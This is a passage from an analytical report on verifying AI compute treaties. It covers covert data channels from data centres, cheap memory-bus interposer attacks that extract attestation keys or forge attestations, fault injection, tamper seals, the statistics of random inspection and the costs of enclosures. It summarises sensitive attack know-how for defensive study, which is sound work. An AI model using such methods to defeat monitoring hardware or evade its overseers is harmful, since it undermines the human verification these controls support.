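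Text is the main weakness, because even at 5 kilobits a second an owner could receive about 310 tokens a second, or 27 million a day. If the model is undeclared, periodic memory wipes would help, since the owner would have to smuggle it back in after every wipe. But wipes do nothing if the owner is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because that model is allowed to be there. Cankaya describes this kind of misuse as the hardest violation to defend against, and lists what an owner could do with a given hidden bandwidth as an open question. Cutting the leak a hundredfold, to 50 bits a second, would take another 20 dB and still let through 270,000 tokens a day. A rule about how models are used therefore can't rely on a bandwidth limit alone. It also needs an account of the site's computing capacity that is accurate enough to reveal the computation used to produce the hidden text.

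Any practical allowance for leaked data is large enough to leak a key. Choi and colleagues built a channel that varies the power on a USB port and carries at most 1 bit a second, which would still leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes. *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of offline cryptocurrency wallets, notes that magnetic signals can carry a wallet's private key out of a metal cage within minutes. A leaked signing key would let the owner forge certificates, so the kilobit allowance can apply only to the accelerators. The guarantee processor has to keep its keys where no accelerator can read them, and its power use and radio emissions must not depend on those keys.

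The owner also has secrets to protect, and Cankaya writes that there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the verifier. Jamming could create such leaks, because it puts the verifier's transmitters beside the owner's racks, and noise that looks random could be a coded message. The verifier can't rule this out by revealing how it generated the noise, even afterwards, because an owner who had recorded the jammed signals could then subtract the noise and recover the signals underneath.

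## Physical attacks, inspections and guards

An owner can get around a guarantee processor through hidden channels, or attack it directly by reading its keys, feeding it false data or making it skip a check. Moving security off the compute die makes such direct attacks easier, because more of the important signals run where ordinary tools can reach them.

Reaching a wire inside a modern chip takes a tool like a focused ion beam, used in a laboratory on one chip at a time. Traces on a circuit board are thousands of times wider and so easier to reach. Memory sockets, card slots and cable connectors are easier still, because manufacturers design them to let technicians swap parts. An attacker can fit an interposer there, a small board that sits between two components and reads or changes the signals between them. The enclosure has to cover all these places, and its wall then becomes the largest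 exposed surface. Petrie and Aarne think that attackers have a bigger advantage in hardware security than in cryptography.

### Attacks on the memory bus

The best recent evidence comes from attacks on the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its main memory. Researchers targeted the trusted execution environments on server CPUs: Intel's SGX, which protects parts of a program, Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and AMD's SEV-SNP. All three encrypt the data they put in memory, so someone who taps the bus should get nothing useful.

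*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus reveal a protected program's pattern of memory use. This kind of attack used to be expensive, with the equipment usually estimated at around $170,000.

Equipment for physical attacks then became much cheaper. In September 2025 KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack developed by its researchers and the University of Birmingham. It used an interposer costing less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. KU Leuven says that anyone with brief access to the motherboard could do this without leaving a trace. According to SecurityWeek, the same team's BadRAM attack had used $10 of equipment against AMD's protection a year earlier. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, which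 did not stop Battering RAM.

A group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published the WireTap attack soon afterwards. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it costs under $1,000 using second-hand electronics. The group extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that this took 45 minutes.

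Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then attacked the current type, DDR5, with equipment that a hobbyist could build for under $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). They took attestation keys from Intel machines with the highest trust status and could then sign false attestations for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no protection, by presenting an Nvidia GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own.

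In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed a cheaper attack on DDR5 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) lists $159 of parts per device when built in batches of ten, not counting research or assembly. Earlier equipment for attacking DDR5 was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new device works at full speed, and a technician can fit it in minutes. On TDX, the researchers made a virtual machine running an attacker's software pass remote attestation as a trusted one.

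| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' attack | 2020 | About $170,000 | Patterns of memory use |
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | $10 | Broke AMD's protection; since fixed in software |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Data from SGX and SEV |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on DDR5 systems; misuse of a GPU's attestation |
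| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | A forged TDX attestation |

The recent attacks exploit two gaps in the memory encryption. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a design for deciding which protected machines to trust, the same data written to the same address always encrypts to the same result until the key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values. The encryption also lacks freshness, meaning that the processor can't distinguish current data from an older version. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers didn't have the first weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers needed up to a terabyte.

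A guarantee processor needs much less memory than a server, so it could use the older and stronger kind of encryption, or keep everything sensitive on its own die. Its designers should also avoid relying on a CPU's attestation. The misuse of the Nvidia attestation shows why a GPU's signed statement has to be tied to the particular machine the GPU is in. The interposers wouldn't fit an accelerator's HBM, which has no socket, but many accelerators share a server with CPUs that use socketed memory.

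Intel and AMD both consider these physical attacks out of scope. Intel repeats an earlier statement to that effect in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Intel has also indicated that a CPU microcode update can't repair the encryption, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

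The attacks are therefore evidence that an accelerator in a hostile owner's hands needs an enclosure. They also show how little an attacker has to spend after getting inside. They don't show whether an enclosure would work, because the servers didn't have one.

DDRop's low price weakens the common argument that physical attacks don't scale. Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state, which is reasonable for work inside a chip but not for work on sockets. At DDRop's price, the parts for 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, or 10,000 accelerators in total, would cost about $200,000 if one device per server were enough. Ansari also expects commercial firms to attack mainly through firmware and licences and leave physical attacks to richer or more determined adversaries, but with equipment this cheap, a company could do both.

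Some services that relied on these protections have responded by checking where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now accept only CPUs in secure cloud data centres, or are preparing to. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded places are harder to attack this way, because fitting an interposer requires physical access. In a treaty, however, the data centre belongs to the party under suspicion, so it is secure only if someone else controls access to the machines.

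### Faults, firmware and root keys

Voltage glitching, the standard attack on secure boot, is one kind of fault injection. Another uses a laser to disturb the chip at the critical moment. Petrie and Aarne cite "Laser Fault Injection on a Budget", a write-up of such an attack on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller. The company had invited the public to break the chip's security and published the results. A similar public contest would suit a guarantee processor, because both governments would then know at least some of the attacks it can't withstand.

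Ansari says that attackers can use commercially available tools to cause voltage glitches and to read secrets from a chip's power use. The tiny security blocks proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* may be vulnerable to both attacks. Ansari doubts the blocks have room for glitch detectors and the extra circuits that hide a key's effect on power use. An enclosure is less exposed because designers can concentrate the defences in one barrier instead of repeating them in thousands of places.

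*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) states that fault injection generally demands more of an attacker than attacks on memory. The paper's own attack used only software. It combined flaws in the firmware and the fuse controller of AMD's EPYC Milan server chips to extract a root seed, the secret from which the chip derives the key that proves its identity.

No enclosure would have prevented that, and an inspector would have found nothing wrong. The same was true of the 2001 attack on IBM's 4758. The root secret therefore has to stay out of reach of the processor's own firmware as well as the owner's tools. One way to do this is to use a separate circuit that signs with the secret but has no command for reading it.

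### Seals in the laboratory and in the field

The public evidence on seals is older and less encouraging than their widespread use suggests. Petrie and Aarne mention broken seals from the Cold War, citing *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices* by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco.

Petrie and Aarne doubt that an owner could do the same across much of a data centre unnoticed, but detection depends on how many seals the inspectors check. If an owner opens 1,000 of 10,000 enclosures and restores each seal so well that only one in a hundred shows a fault, the chance that all 1,000 are faultless is less than 1 in 20,000. This supports Petrie and Aarne's view, but only about ten seals would show a fault. An inspector who examines 300 of the 10,000 seals at random has a 26% chance of finding at least one of those ten, and one who examines 6,000 has a 99.99% chance.

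Seals are therefore most useful when inspectors can check them quickly enough to cover most of the site. Inspectors might manage this with a camera that compares each seal with its earlier photograph. Seals that each take an hour to check in a laboratory would be harder to forge, but inspectors would check far fewer of them.

An attack that works in a laboratory also may not work in a data centre, because the laboratory team has unlimited time and nobody watching, while an owner under inspection may be short of time and observed. However, Cankaya points out that an owner can practise in secret on replicas and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. A one-in-a-hundred fault rate could then fall considerably before the first real attempt.

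### Tampering before delivery

Ansari considers supply-chain tampering a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual devices, because a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging can end up in an entire production run. Petrie and Aarne give two examples specific to flexHEGs. A state that helps design the enclosure could leave it open to one particular laser attack, or could design the interlock so that two supposedly separate circuits affect each other electrically under certain conditions. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention a smaller operation, in which someone adds interposers or altered memory modules to a server in transit.

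Inspectors can look for such changes at several depths, which MIRI describes as a trade-off between thoroughness and disruption:

| Inspection | What it can find | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Looking, or measuring from outside | Obvious violations, such as an enclosure that leaks radio signals | Little; inspectors could cover most of a site's pods |
| Opening and disassembling a server | Undeclared parts, such as an extra hard drive | Downtime |
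| X-ray comparison with a known good part | Departures from the declared design | Downtime |
| Destructive teardown | Parts hidden deep in other components | Loss of the device or component |

X-ray comparison is an established way to detect counterfeit electronics, and the SL5 security standard requires it. The evidence for teardowns, in the last row, is weaker. MIRI's survey describes its confidence in them as an intuition, and leaves open whether they favour the inspector or the person hiding something. But inspectors who can take a device home have almost unlimited time, and the owner can't know what their laboratory would miss.

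Opening a sealed unit also destroys the evidence that nobody had opened it before. Inspectors should therefore record the condition of the seal before they open the unit, and afterwards the unit has to go through the same supervised closing as after a repair.

### When cheating stops paying

No enclosure has to be unbreakable to deter a covert adversary. Cankaya takes the condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. An owner has no reason to cheat if

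*P* × *L* > *G*,

where *P* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss the owner would suffer if caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. If getting caught would cost ten times as much as the owner hopes to gain, a detection chance just above 10% is enough.

For a state, *L* depends on what the other side would do. Cankaya warns that a failed check doesn't come with a label saying whether the cause was a cheat, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. If the owner can plausibly blame a malfunction, detection may have no consequences. Adding a factor *a*, the chance that the other side accepts the finding and acts on it, gives

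*P* × *a* × *L* > *G*.

If a verifier detects 95% of violations but persuades its government to act on only 30% of those, about 29% of violations lead to action. Better evidence can therefore deter violations as much as better sensors can. If governments acted on every anomaly, however, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ends in a finding of either error or malice.

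The gain *G* depends on how many devices the owner has to break. Petrie and Aarne note that breaking one may be enough to steal secrets, whereas escaping a licensing rule could require breaking thousands or millions. A good protocol requires the owner to break many, for instance by preventing the use of a single stolen signing key to attest for a whole cluster.

### What random inspection can find

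MIRI gives the standard formula for *P* when inspectors check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of devices has been altered and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of devices have been altered, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample of 300 works about as well for 100,000 accelerators as for 10,000, which makes random inspection attractive for large data centres.

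The formula assumes that an inspector who examines an altered device always recognises it. If the inspector succeeds only with probability *d*, each inspection finds a case with probability *dp*, and so

*P* = 1 − (1 − *dp*)^*n*.

For *p* = 1%, this gives:

| Chance of recognising an altered device (*d*) | Detection with 300 inspections | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
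| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 3% | About 30,000 |

An inspector who misses nine in ten altered devices needs ten times as many inspections to have the same chance of finding one. The effect is the same as if the owner had altered a tenth as many devices. If one device in 10,000 is altered, 300 perfect inspections have a 3% chance of finding it. To deter the owner, the loss from getting caught would then have to be about 34 times the gain.

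Even with this correction, the estimate is too high if the misses have a common cause. Repeating an inspection can catch tampering that the inspector missed by chance, perhaps because of tiredness or a poor photograph, but not tampering that the method can't detect. If the verifier thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner has a technique the method can't detect, no number of inspections of that type can raise *P* above 70%. An owner who has practised on replicas will choose the techniques that inspectors miss.

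In the extreme case, every chip in a production run has a backdoor. The first teardown will then be of an altered chip, so detection depends on whether the laboratory recognises the change. If it doesn't, another 299 teardowns of the same kind probably won't reveal it either. Mixing methods is much better than repeating one. A verifier might photograph every seal, X-ray a few hundred boards and take a few dozen apart, choosing boards at random and without notice each time.

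An owner who can fit an interposer in minutes can remove it just as quickly. If the owner alters 1% of the servers for one week a year and then removes the devices, 300 inspections spread over the year have about a 6% chance of finding one in place. A seal stays broken after the interposer is removed, so the inspector no longer has to arrive during that week. This raises the chance of detection back to 95%, provided that the owner can't restore the seal.

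Owners can also keep altered devices away from inspectors. Petrie and Aarne foresee a company reporting a small number of devices as "lost" or otherwise unavailable. If inspectors accepted such excuses for 1% of the site's devices, the company could use them to withhold every altered device the inspectors asked to see. Inspectors therefore have to count an unexplained absence as a failed inspection.

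Inspections can also wrongly accuse honest owners. If an inspection wrongly flags 1% of intact devices, checking 300 devices at an honest site has a 95% chance of producing at least one false accusation. Requiring a positive result from a second, independent test with the same error rate cuts that chance to 3%. It also misses more altered devices, because two independent tests that each detect 80% of them will both flag only 64%.

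### Guards or seals

The writers who have thought most about this disagree on what should carry the main burden of security.

| | Main protection | Role of inspectors and guards | Standard to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | Enclosures in layers, with a guarantee processor inside | Random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers support the hardware | Breaking the rules costs most actors more than it is worth |
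| Cankaya | Control over who enters the site and what they touch | Essential; seals and PUFs are extra layers | Evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter |
| Ansari | Hardware that shows evidence of tampering | Inspections, cross-sections of chips and checks of the register find the evidence | An attack leaves traces that someone can later detect |

Petrie and Aarne argue that imperfect verification can still be useful, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. This is a poor example, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

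Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, "if ever", be able to guarantee that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with unguarded hardware. The main reason is that the verifier doesn't know what the adversary can do. A designer can test an enclosure against known attacks, but a state may have others. Guards can notice a person opening a rack without knowing how the attack works. Cankaya would therefore monitor four things continuously: who enters and which devices they touch, radio and sound from the servers, the cabling of the verifier's equipment, and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check everything else by random sample.

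Guards can take bribes, and a guard from the verifier's country may also be a spy. Cankaya proposes teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other, and MIRI suggests multinational guards. A conspiracy among staff can also last a long time. Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed, and they expect that a state could involve hundreds of people in one.

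Guards and enclosures make up for each other's weaknesses. An enclosure increases the time and equipment that an attack needs, and guards limit both. A guard would find it hard to spot someone installing a $159 interposer in a few minutes during ordinary repairs. If the attacker first had to spend several hours with a precision drill, a camera would probably be enough to detect the attack. Seals also help when guards miss an attack, because an inspector can find the broken seal later.

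Cankaya is more convincing about what should come first. Guards and cameras are available now and protect against attacks nobody has thought of, whereas no capable attacker has yet publicly tested an enclosure for accelerators. Cankaya's taps also leave less to guard than flexHEGs, which put a signing key worth stealing on every board. Petrie and Aarne implicitly accept much of this, since the first project in their roadmap is a tamper-evident enclosure that may combine seals, locks and cameras, with red-team tests under realistic conditions.

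Ansari's standard comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses seals, cameras and inspections to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency tries to ensure that other countries find out about a diversion, rather than to make diversion impossible. This standard works well against a covert adversary, because an owner who needs secrecy fails once evidence of tampering appears. It is also easier to achieve than a tamper-proof chip, and inspectors can test it by trying to open enclosures without leaving traces.

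### An owner who stops hiding

None of these calculations apply to an overt adversary. A state that has decided to leave a treaty has already accepted the consequences, so a higher chance of detection doesn't deter it. Seals and inspections then give only a warning, and the state can expel the guards.

One nuclear precedent is North Korea, which cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon reactor site and expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond.

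Accelerators would give much less warning than nuclear material, because they can start forbidden work on the day the owner breaks the seals. A state with 100,000 accelerators that each do 10^15 operations a second could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. Tamper evidence is a good standard for nuclear material partly because turning the material into a weapon takes time. For AI hardware, it works only if the other side can respond within days or weeks, or if the limits are so low that breaking out of them takes much longer.

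A tamper response that disables the accelerator could restore some of that time. Let *s* be the share of accelerators that the state manages to open without destroying them. For *N* accelerators with a peak rate of *R* operations a second, the time to reach a total of *F* operations is

*t* = *F* / (*s* × *N* × *R*).

For the same 100,000 accelerators and 10^26 operations:

| Share opened successfully (*s*) | Working accelerators | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
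|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 12 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | 116 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3.2 years |

These times exclude the work of opening the enclosures, which could add months or years. Even an imperfect response is valuable, since an enclosure that withstands nine attacks in ten would delay the state by more than three months and make it lose 90,000 accelerators. That loss is also a deterrent, even for an owner who doesn't care about being exposed.

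However, the state can raise *s* before it leaves by practising on replicas or on enclosures that it bought legally, and it may do this for years. After an open break, it no longer needs secrecy, which had limited how many people it could involve, how much noise they could make and what equipment they could bring in. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts looking for flaws at that point, and then a systematic process for disabling the guarantee hardware on each accelerator in turn. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software would be worse, because the state could exploit it across its entire fleet and *s* would approach 100% without anyone opening an enclosure.

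Nobody has published a success rate for a state-level attack on any enclosure, so negotiators can't yet know which row of the table applies. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced defences than commercial products. They suggest treating an enclosure that can resist openly hostile states as a separate project, and think governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

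## What an enclosure costs per accelerator

Under a treaty, every party would pay for enclosures on all its AI hardware, including hardware that never breaks a rule. To estimate the burden, add up the costs of one enclosure and divide by the value of what it protects:

added cost = (*P* + *D*/*N* + *R*) / *V* + *s*.

*P* is the price of parts and assembly, including the guarantee processor. *D* is the cost of designing and testing the enclosure, and *N* is the number of enclosures made. *R* is the running costs over the enclosure's life, such as downtime, inspections and guards. *V* is the price of the hardware inside, and *s* is the share of computing performance lost. Lost performance counts as a cost because an owner whose accelerators run 1% slower has to buy about 1% more of them.

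*P* depends mainly on the enclosure's size and the heat it has to let out, while *V* ranges from under a thousand dollars to several million. An enclosure that is a trivial expense for one device can therefore be unreasonably expensive for another.

### The published figures

Without asking buyers, Petrie and Aarne make what they call a rough guess that owners would tolerate an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical use, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is high-level support. They want to avoid a significant increase in the cost of the whole data centre, which allows a larger percentage increase per accelerator. If accelerators make up two-thirds of that cost, 2% of the total is 3% of the price of the accelerators. Cankaya, who also did not ask buyers, expects political and commercial acceptance of retrofitted monitoring to depend on keeping its cost below 10% of the hardware's,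 and ideally below 1%.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects total 52 to about 92 person-years, with only 2 to 10 of those for the enclosure. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, labour would cost $16 million to $28 million, including $0.6 million to $3 million for the enclosure. The rest of the budget would have to cover making test chips and integrating everything in a real data centre. The plan covers only a tamper-evident enclosure, and they don't estimate the cost of one that could withstand attack by a state.

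The 2024 proof of concept had a target of under $5,000 per unit, which left less than $2,500 for everything except the AI processor. It was not meant to be fully secure, so it is weak evidence of what a secure enclosure would cost. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues saw no major reason to expect a high cost per enclosure, but said the cost would depend on the design.

MIRI estimates from a list of parts that an enclosure for a pod of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or $61 to $260 for each of the pod's 576 GPUs. That is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's value at $4 million a rack. The steel for the walls costs $310 to $445, and shaping it costs more. The range is wide mainly because of the power filters, which are still largely handmade. For the low end, MIRI added up the prices of a filter's components and doubled the total to cover assembly and testing. All the prices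 assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide.

MIRI's enclosure is meant to block hidden data channels, so the estimate covers metal walls, filters, jammers and sensors, but not a tamper-detecting mesh, a guarantee processor or a way to disable the accelerators. Optical conversion for a training pod could also cost more than everything else on the list, since 1,152 transceivers at $500 each would come to $576,000, or 1.8% of the pod's value. The estimate of 0.1% to 0.5% is therefore reasonable for a pod that only runs models, but too low for a complete flexHEG.

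Certified security modules are the closest existing product, but their prices would be a poor guide to the cost of an accelerator enclosure. Those prices also cover the processor, software and certification, and the modules give off far less heat than an accelerator.

### A rack, a board and a card

Reported prices for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack vary widely. Lockwood gives a rumoured $3.7 million to $4 million, Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* gives about $5 million based on purchase orders reviewed in August 2026, and Tom's Hardware has reported $6 million to $6.5 million. Morgan Stanley estimates that the newer Vera Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million, including $55,000 for each GPU, according to Tom's Hardware.

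TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000* gives an older estimate of $60,000 to $70,000 for a single board with two GPUs and a CPU, or $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. At the low end of the market, TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB300 'Blackwell Ultra' AI GPU* listed the RTX A2000, a small workstation card, at $598 in April 2026.

The table applies Petrie and Aarne's tolerances to three round prices and adds an invented enclosure that costs $500.

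| Hardware | 2% allows | 5% allows | 20% allows | A $500 enclosure adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million rack | $80,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | 0.01% |
| $30,000 board | $600 | $1,500 | $6,000 | 1.7% |
| $1,000 card | $20 | $50 | $200 | 50% |

Enclosing a rack would cost more than $500, but MIRI puts the parts at no more than $18,750 a rack, less than a quarter of what the 2% tolerance allows. Buyers have already absorbed larger increases for ordinary components. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, reports that the circuit boards in one rack went from $35,100 in the Blackwell generation to $116,730 in Rubin. That increase is more than four times MIRI's highest figure for a rack.

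A $500 enclosure for the board just fits within the 2% limit if the design cost, running costs and lost performance together add no more than another $100. The same enclosure would add only 0.9% to the price of a $55,000 Rubin GPU, so individual enclosures become easier to afford as accelerator prices rise.

An allowance of 2% of the card's price is $20, which has to cover the mesh, the sensing circuit, the guarantee processor and assembly. If an inspector costs $60 an hour, one 20-minute visit would use the whole $20, even if the parts were free. The same visit would cost less than 0.1% of the board's price.

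Enclosures also cost more, relative to the board's value, on older hardware. If a board that cost $30,000 new is now worth $5,000, retrofitting it with the $500 enclosure costs 10% of its current value. An agreement that covered old accelerators would therefore impose its highest relative costs on the hardware with the least useful life left.

### Design cost and small production runs

Spreading a design cost of *D* over *N* units worth *V* each adds a fraction *D*/(*N* × *V*) to the cost of each unit, so the effect depends on the total value of the hardware sold with the enclosure. To keep the increase to 1%, that total has to be 100 times the design cost, which is $1 billion for a $10 million programme or $10 billion for a $100 million one.

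| Hardware | Units needed to keep a $10 million programme to 1% | Units needed for a $100 million programme |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million rack | 250 | 2,500 |
| $30,000 board | 33,000 | 333,000 |
| $1,000 card | 1 million | 10 million |

Nvidia could spread even the larger sum over part of one year's sales. Popular consumer cards also sell in large enough numbers to make the design cost manageable, but the parts would still be too expensive.

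Small manufacturers would have to spread development costs over fewer accelerators. Suppose a start-up sells 5,000 photonic accelerators at $10,000 each, or $50 million in total. It could reuse a published guarantee processor, but it would need an enclosure that fits its board and software to translate its chip's programs into the common format. If this work took as long as Petrie and Aarne expect for leading accelerators, it would require 6 to 14 person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, that would cost $1.8 million to $4.2 million, or 3.6% to 8.4% of the start-up's total sales, before it had bought any parts. A country in its first years of making accelerators might be in the same position. Although the design is meant to suit any kind of compute chip, it would cost the most per accelerator for the least common kinds.

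A standard outer size such as MGX helps spread the enclosure's design cost across hardware generations. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72 uses the third generation of the MGX design, and Lockwood notes that the two previous racks, the GB200 and GB300, look identical and use the same power and cooling equipment. A rack enclosure might therefore need only modest changes between generations, mainly to let out more heat.

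The savings are smaller for enclosures inside the rack. Lockwood reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise's version of the GB300 tray has a liquid manifold in place of the GB200 tray's row of fans. An enclosure for the whole rack would need little change, but one that fitted closely around the boards might need new openings and new tests. Google and Cerebras use their own rack designs, so each would need a separate enclosure design, whether for the whole rack or only the boards. A start-up could avoid most of the enclosure cost by fitting its boards into a standard rack, but the interlock would monitor less of the computation.

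### Sealing cheap cards together

Petrie and colleagues allow for several cards to share one enclosure and one guarantee processor, which could make cheap cards affordable to protect. A $500 enclosure stays within 2% of the hardware's value if the hardware inside is worth at least $25,000, which means 25 of the $1,000 cards. An enclosure for 25 cards would cost more than one for a single card, so the group would have to be larger to stay within 2%.

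Workstation cards that already share a server are much easier to group. HelixML's *The $175K Server That Replaces Your Cloud AI Bill* (2026) advertises a machine with eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards for $175,000. Two percent of that price is $3,500, enough for a fairly elaborate enclosure.

When several cards share an enclosure, nobody can remove one to repair or resell it without breaking the seal on the rest. For the verifier, traffic inside the larger enclosure goes unmonitored, and more hardware is lost to each breach. Grouping also doesn't help with cards in homes and small offices, where a building may have only one or two.

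### Leaving cheap cards out

Exempting those cards would spare millions of people an enclosure that costs half as much as the card. The danger is that someone collects many exempt cards in one place. Suppose a $1,000 card does 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of what a $30,000 board does. About 32,000 cards running continuously at full speed could do 10^26 operations in a year and would cost $32 million. The same work would take about 3,200 boards, which would cost $95 million.

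The cards would do worse than this in training, because their slow links would leave them waiting for data much of the time. Slow links matter less for running many copies of a small model, where each card can work alone. A verifier might therefore accept an exemption for the cards from a rule about large training runs, but not from one about what models are used for.

A price threshold would also be a poor way to define the exemption, because prices change from week to week and manufacturers would have a reason to price products just below it. Limits on a card's speed, memory and links would be harder to exploit. Memory matters because cards that each cost far less than a leading accelerator can together hold a large model. HelixML's server has 768 gigabytes across eight such cards, enough for a 700-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. A treaty that exempted those cards would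 leave out hardware that can run a very capable model.

An exempt card has no guarantee processor, so it can't enforce a limit on how many cards work together. The verifier would have to look for large collections of these cards by other means, such as sales records, electricity use or inspections of suspicious buildings. Some of the money saved on enclosures would go to that search.

### Running costs

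For expensive hardware, the parts are likely to be one of the smaller costs. A rack of 72 GB300 GPUs that is out of service for a day could lose $5,000 to $31,000 in rent, about as much as MIRI's parts for that rack. This estimate uses the rental prices in AlgeriaTech's *A Single Rack With More Compute Than Entire Data Centers*, which range from $2.90 to $18 per GPU per hour. The loss is smaller if the owner would have left the GPUs idle anyway. Wing likewise argues that an ordinary buyer should care more about utilisation and useful life than about the purchase price.

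The next table works out the added cost for a $4 million rack over three years. The parts are MIRI's. The other rows rest on these assumptions:

- A $50 million design programme covers 10,000 racks.
- Extra inspections and repairs take each rack out of service for one day a year.
- The owner wipes the memory for half an hour each week. (Cankaya expects wiping a pod's working memory to take tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives to take hours.)
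- The verifier adds five guard posts, each with five people to cover all shifts, at $150,000 per person per year. The low figure is for a site with 100,000 GPUs and the high one for a site with 10,000.
- Encryption slows the work by between nothing and 7%. The upper figure comes from Chugh, in *GPU Confidential Computing*, who cites a study that found an overhead below 7% for most inference requests.

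| Cost | Share of the rack's price over three years |
|---|---|
| Parts | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Design | 0.1% |
| Downtime | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Memory wipes | 0.3% |
| Guards | 0.2% to 2.0% |
| Lost performance | 0% to 7% |
| Total | About 1% to 12% |

The parts make up only a third of the total, even with MIRI's highest figure for them and the lowest figure for everything else. The low total is within what Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable for typical use, while the high total would need strong political support. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from lost performance, so testing how much a guarantee processor slows real workloads would narrow the range more than a more accurate price estimate for power filters.

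Once installed, filters waste some power, leak current and take up space, according to Power Systems Design. The wasted power is probably a minor expense. If filters wasted 1% of a rack's 140 kilowatts, they would use about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The floor space could cost more in a crowded data hall.

The total excludes three possible costs because they depend so heavily on the design. The first is false alarms. If an alarm destroys the hardware, the rate assumed earlier, one false alarm per enclosure per century, would cost the owner 3% of the hardware over three years. That loss would exceed the tolerance for typical use even if the enclosures were free.

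An owner also sets aside capacity to avoid opening a rack. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, as assumed earlier, the owner of a rack sealed for three years would have to plan on 57 working GPUs instead of the usual 64. This cuts guaranteed capacity by 11%, although the extra spares could do low-priority work until the owner needed them.

The third cost is destructive inspection. MIRI notes that inspecting a sample of ten racks would mean disassembling or destroying tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time. At $4 million a rack, one such inspection would cost $40 million, which is about 7% of the value of a site with 10,000 GPUs but only 0.1% of the value of a national fleet of 10,000 racks. Verifiers could keep this cost down by drawing one sample from the whole fleet instead of a separate sample at each site.

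Some of the spending would happen without a treaty. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already calls for shielded rack enclosures, controlled entrances and filtered power for systems that handle protected models, and Nvidia's newest racks encrypt their links. A developer that had met the standard would pay only for what the treaty added, such as the guarantee processor and the verifier's guards and inspectors.

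Owners can also spend money on guards instead of on some of the enclosure's more expensive features. A forum post, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, argues that in a place as well guarded as a military base, the tamper protection needn't be fully reliable and technicians can be allowed to maintain the box. Allowing maintenance would also reduce the need for spares. Relying on guards makes sense only if the verifier trusts them, and it is best suited to a large site, where each guard covers more hardware.

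Buying more enclosures can also save money. If a tray enclosure cost $500, sealing all 18 trays in a rack separately would cost $9,000. At the same failure rate, a rack has 3.6 failures a year. If technicians had to shut down the whole rack for a day each time, the owner would lose at least $18,000 a year in rent. With separately sealed trays, each failure would stop only one tray and the loss would fall to about $1,000 a year, so the extra enclosures would pay for themselves in just over six months.
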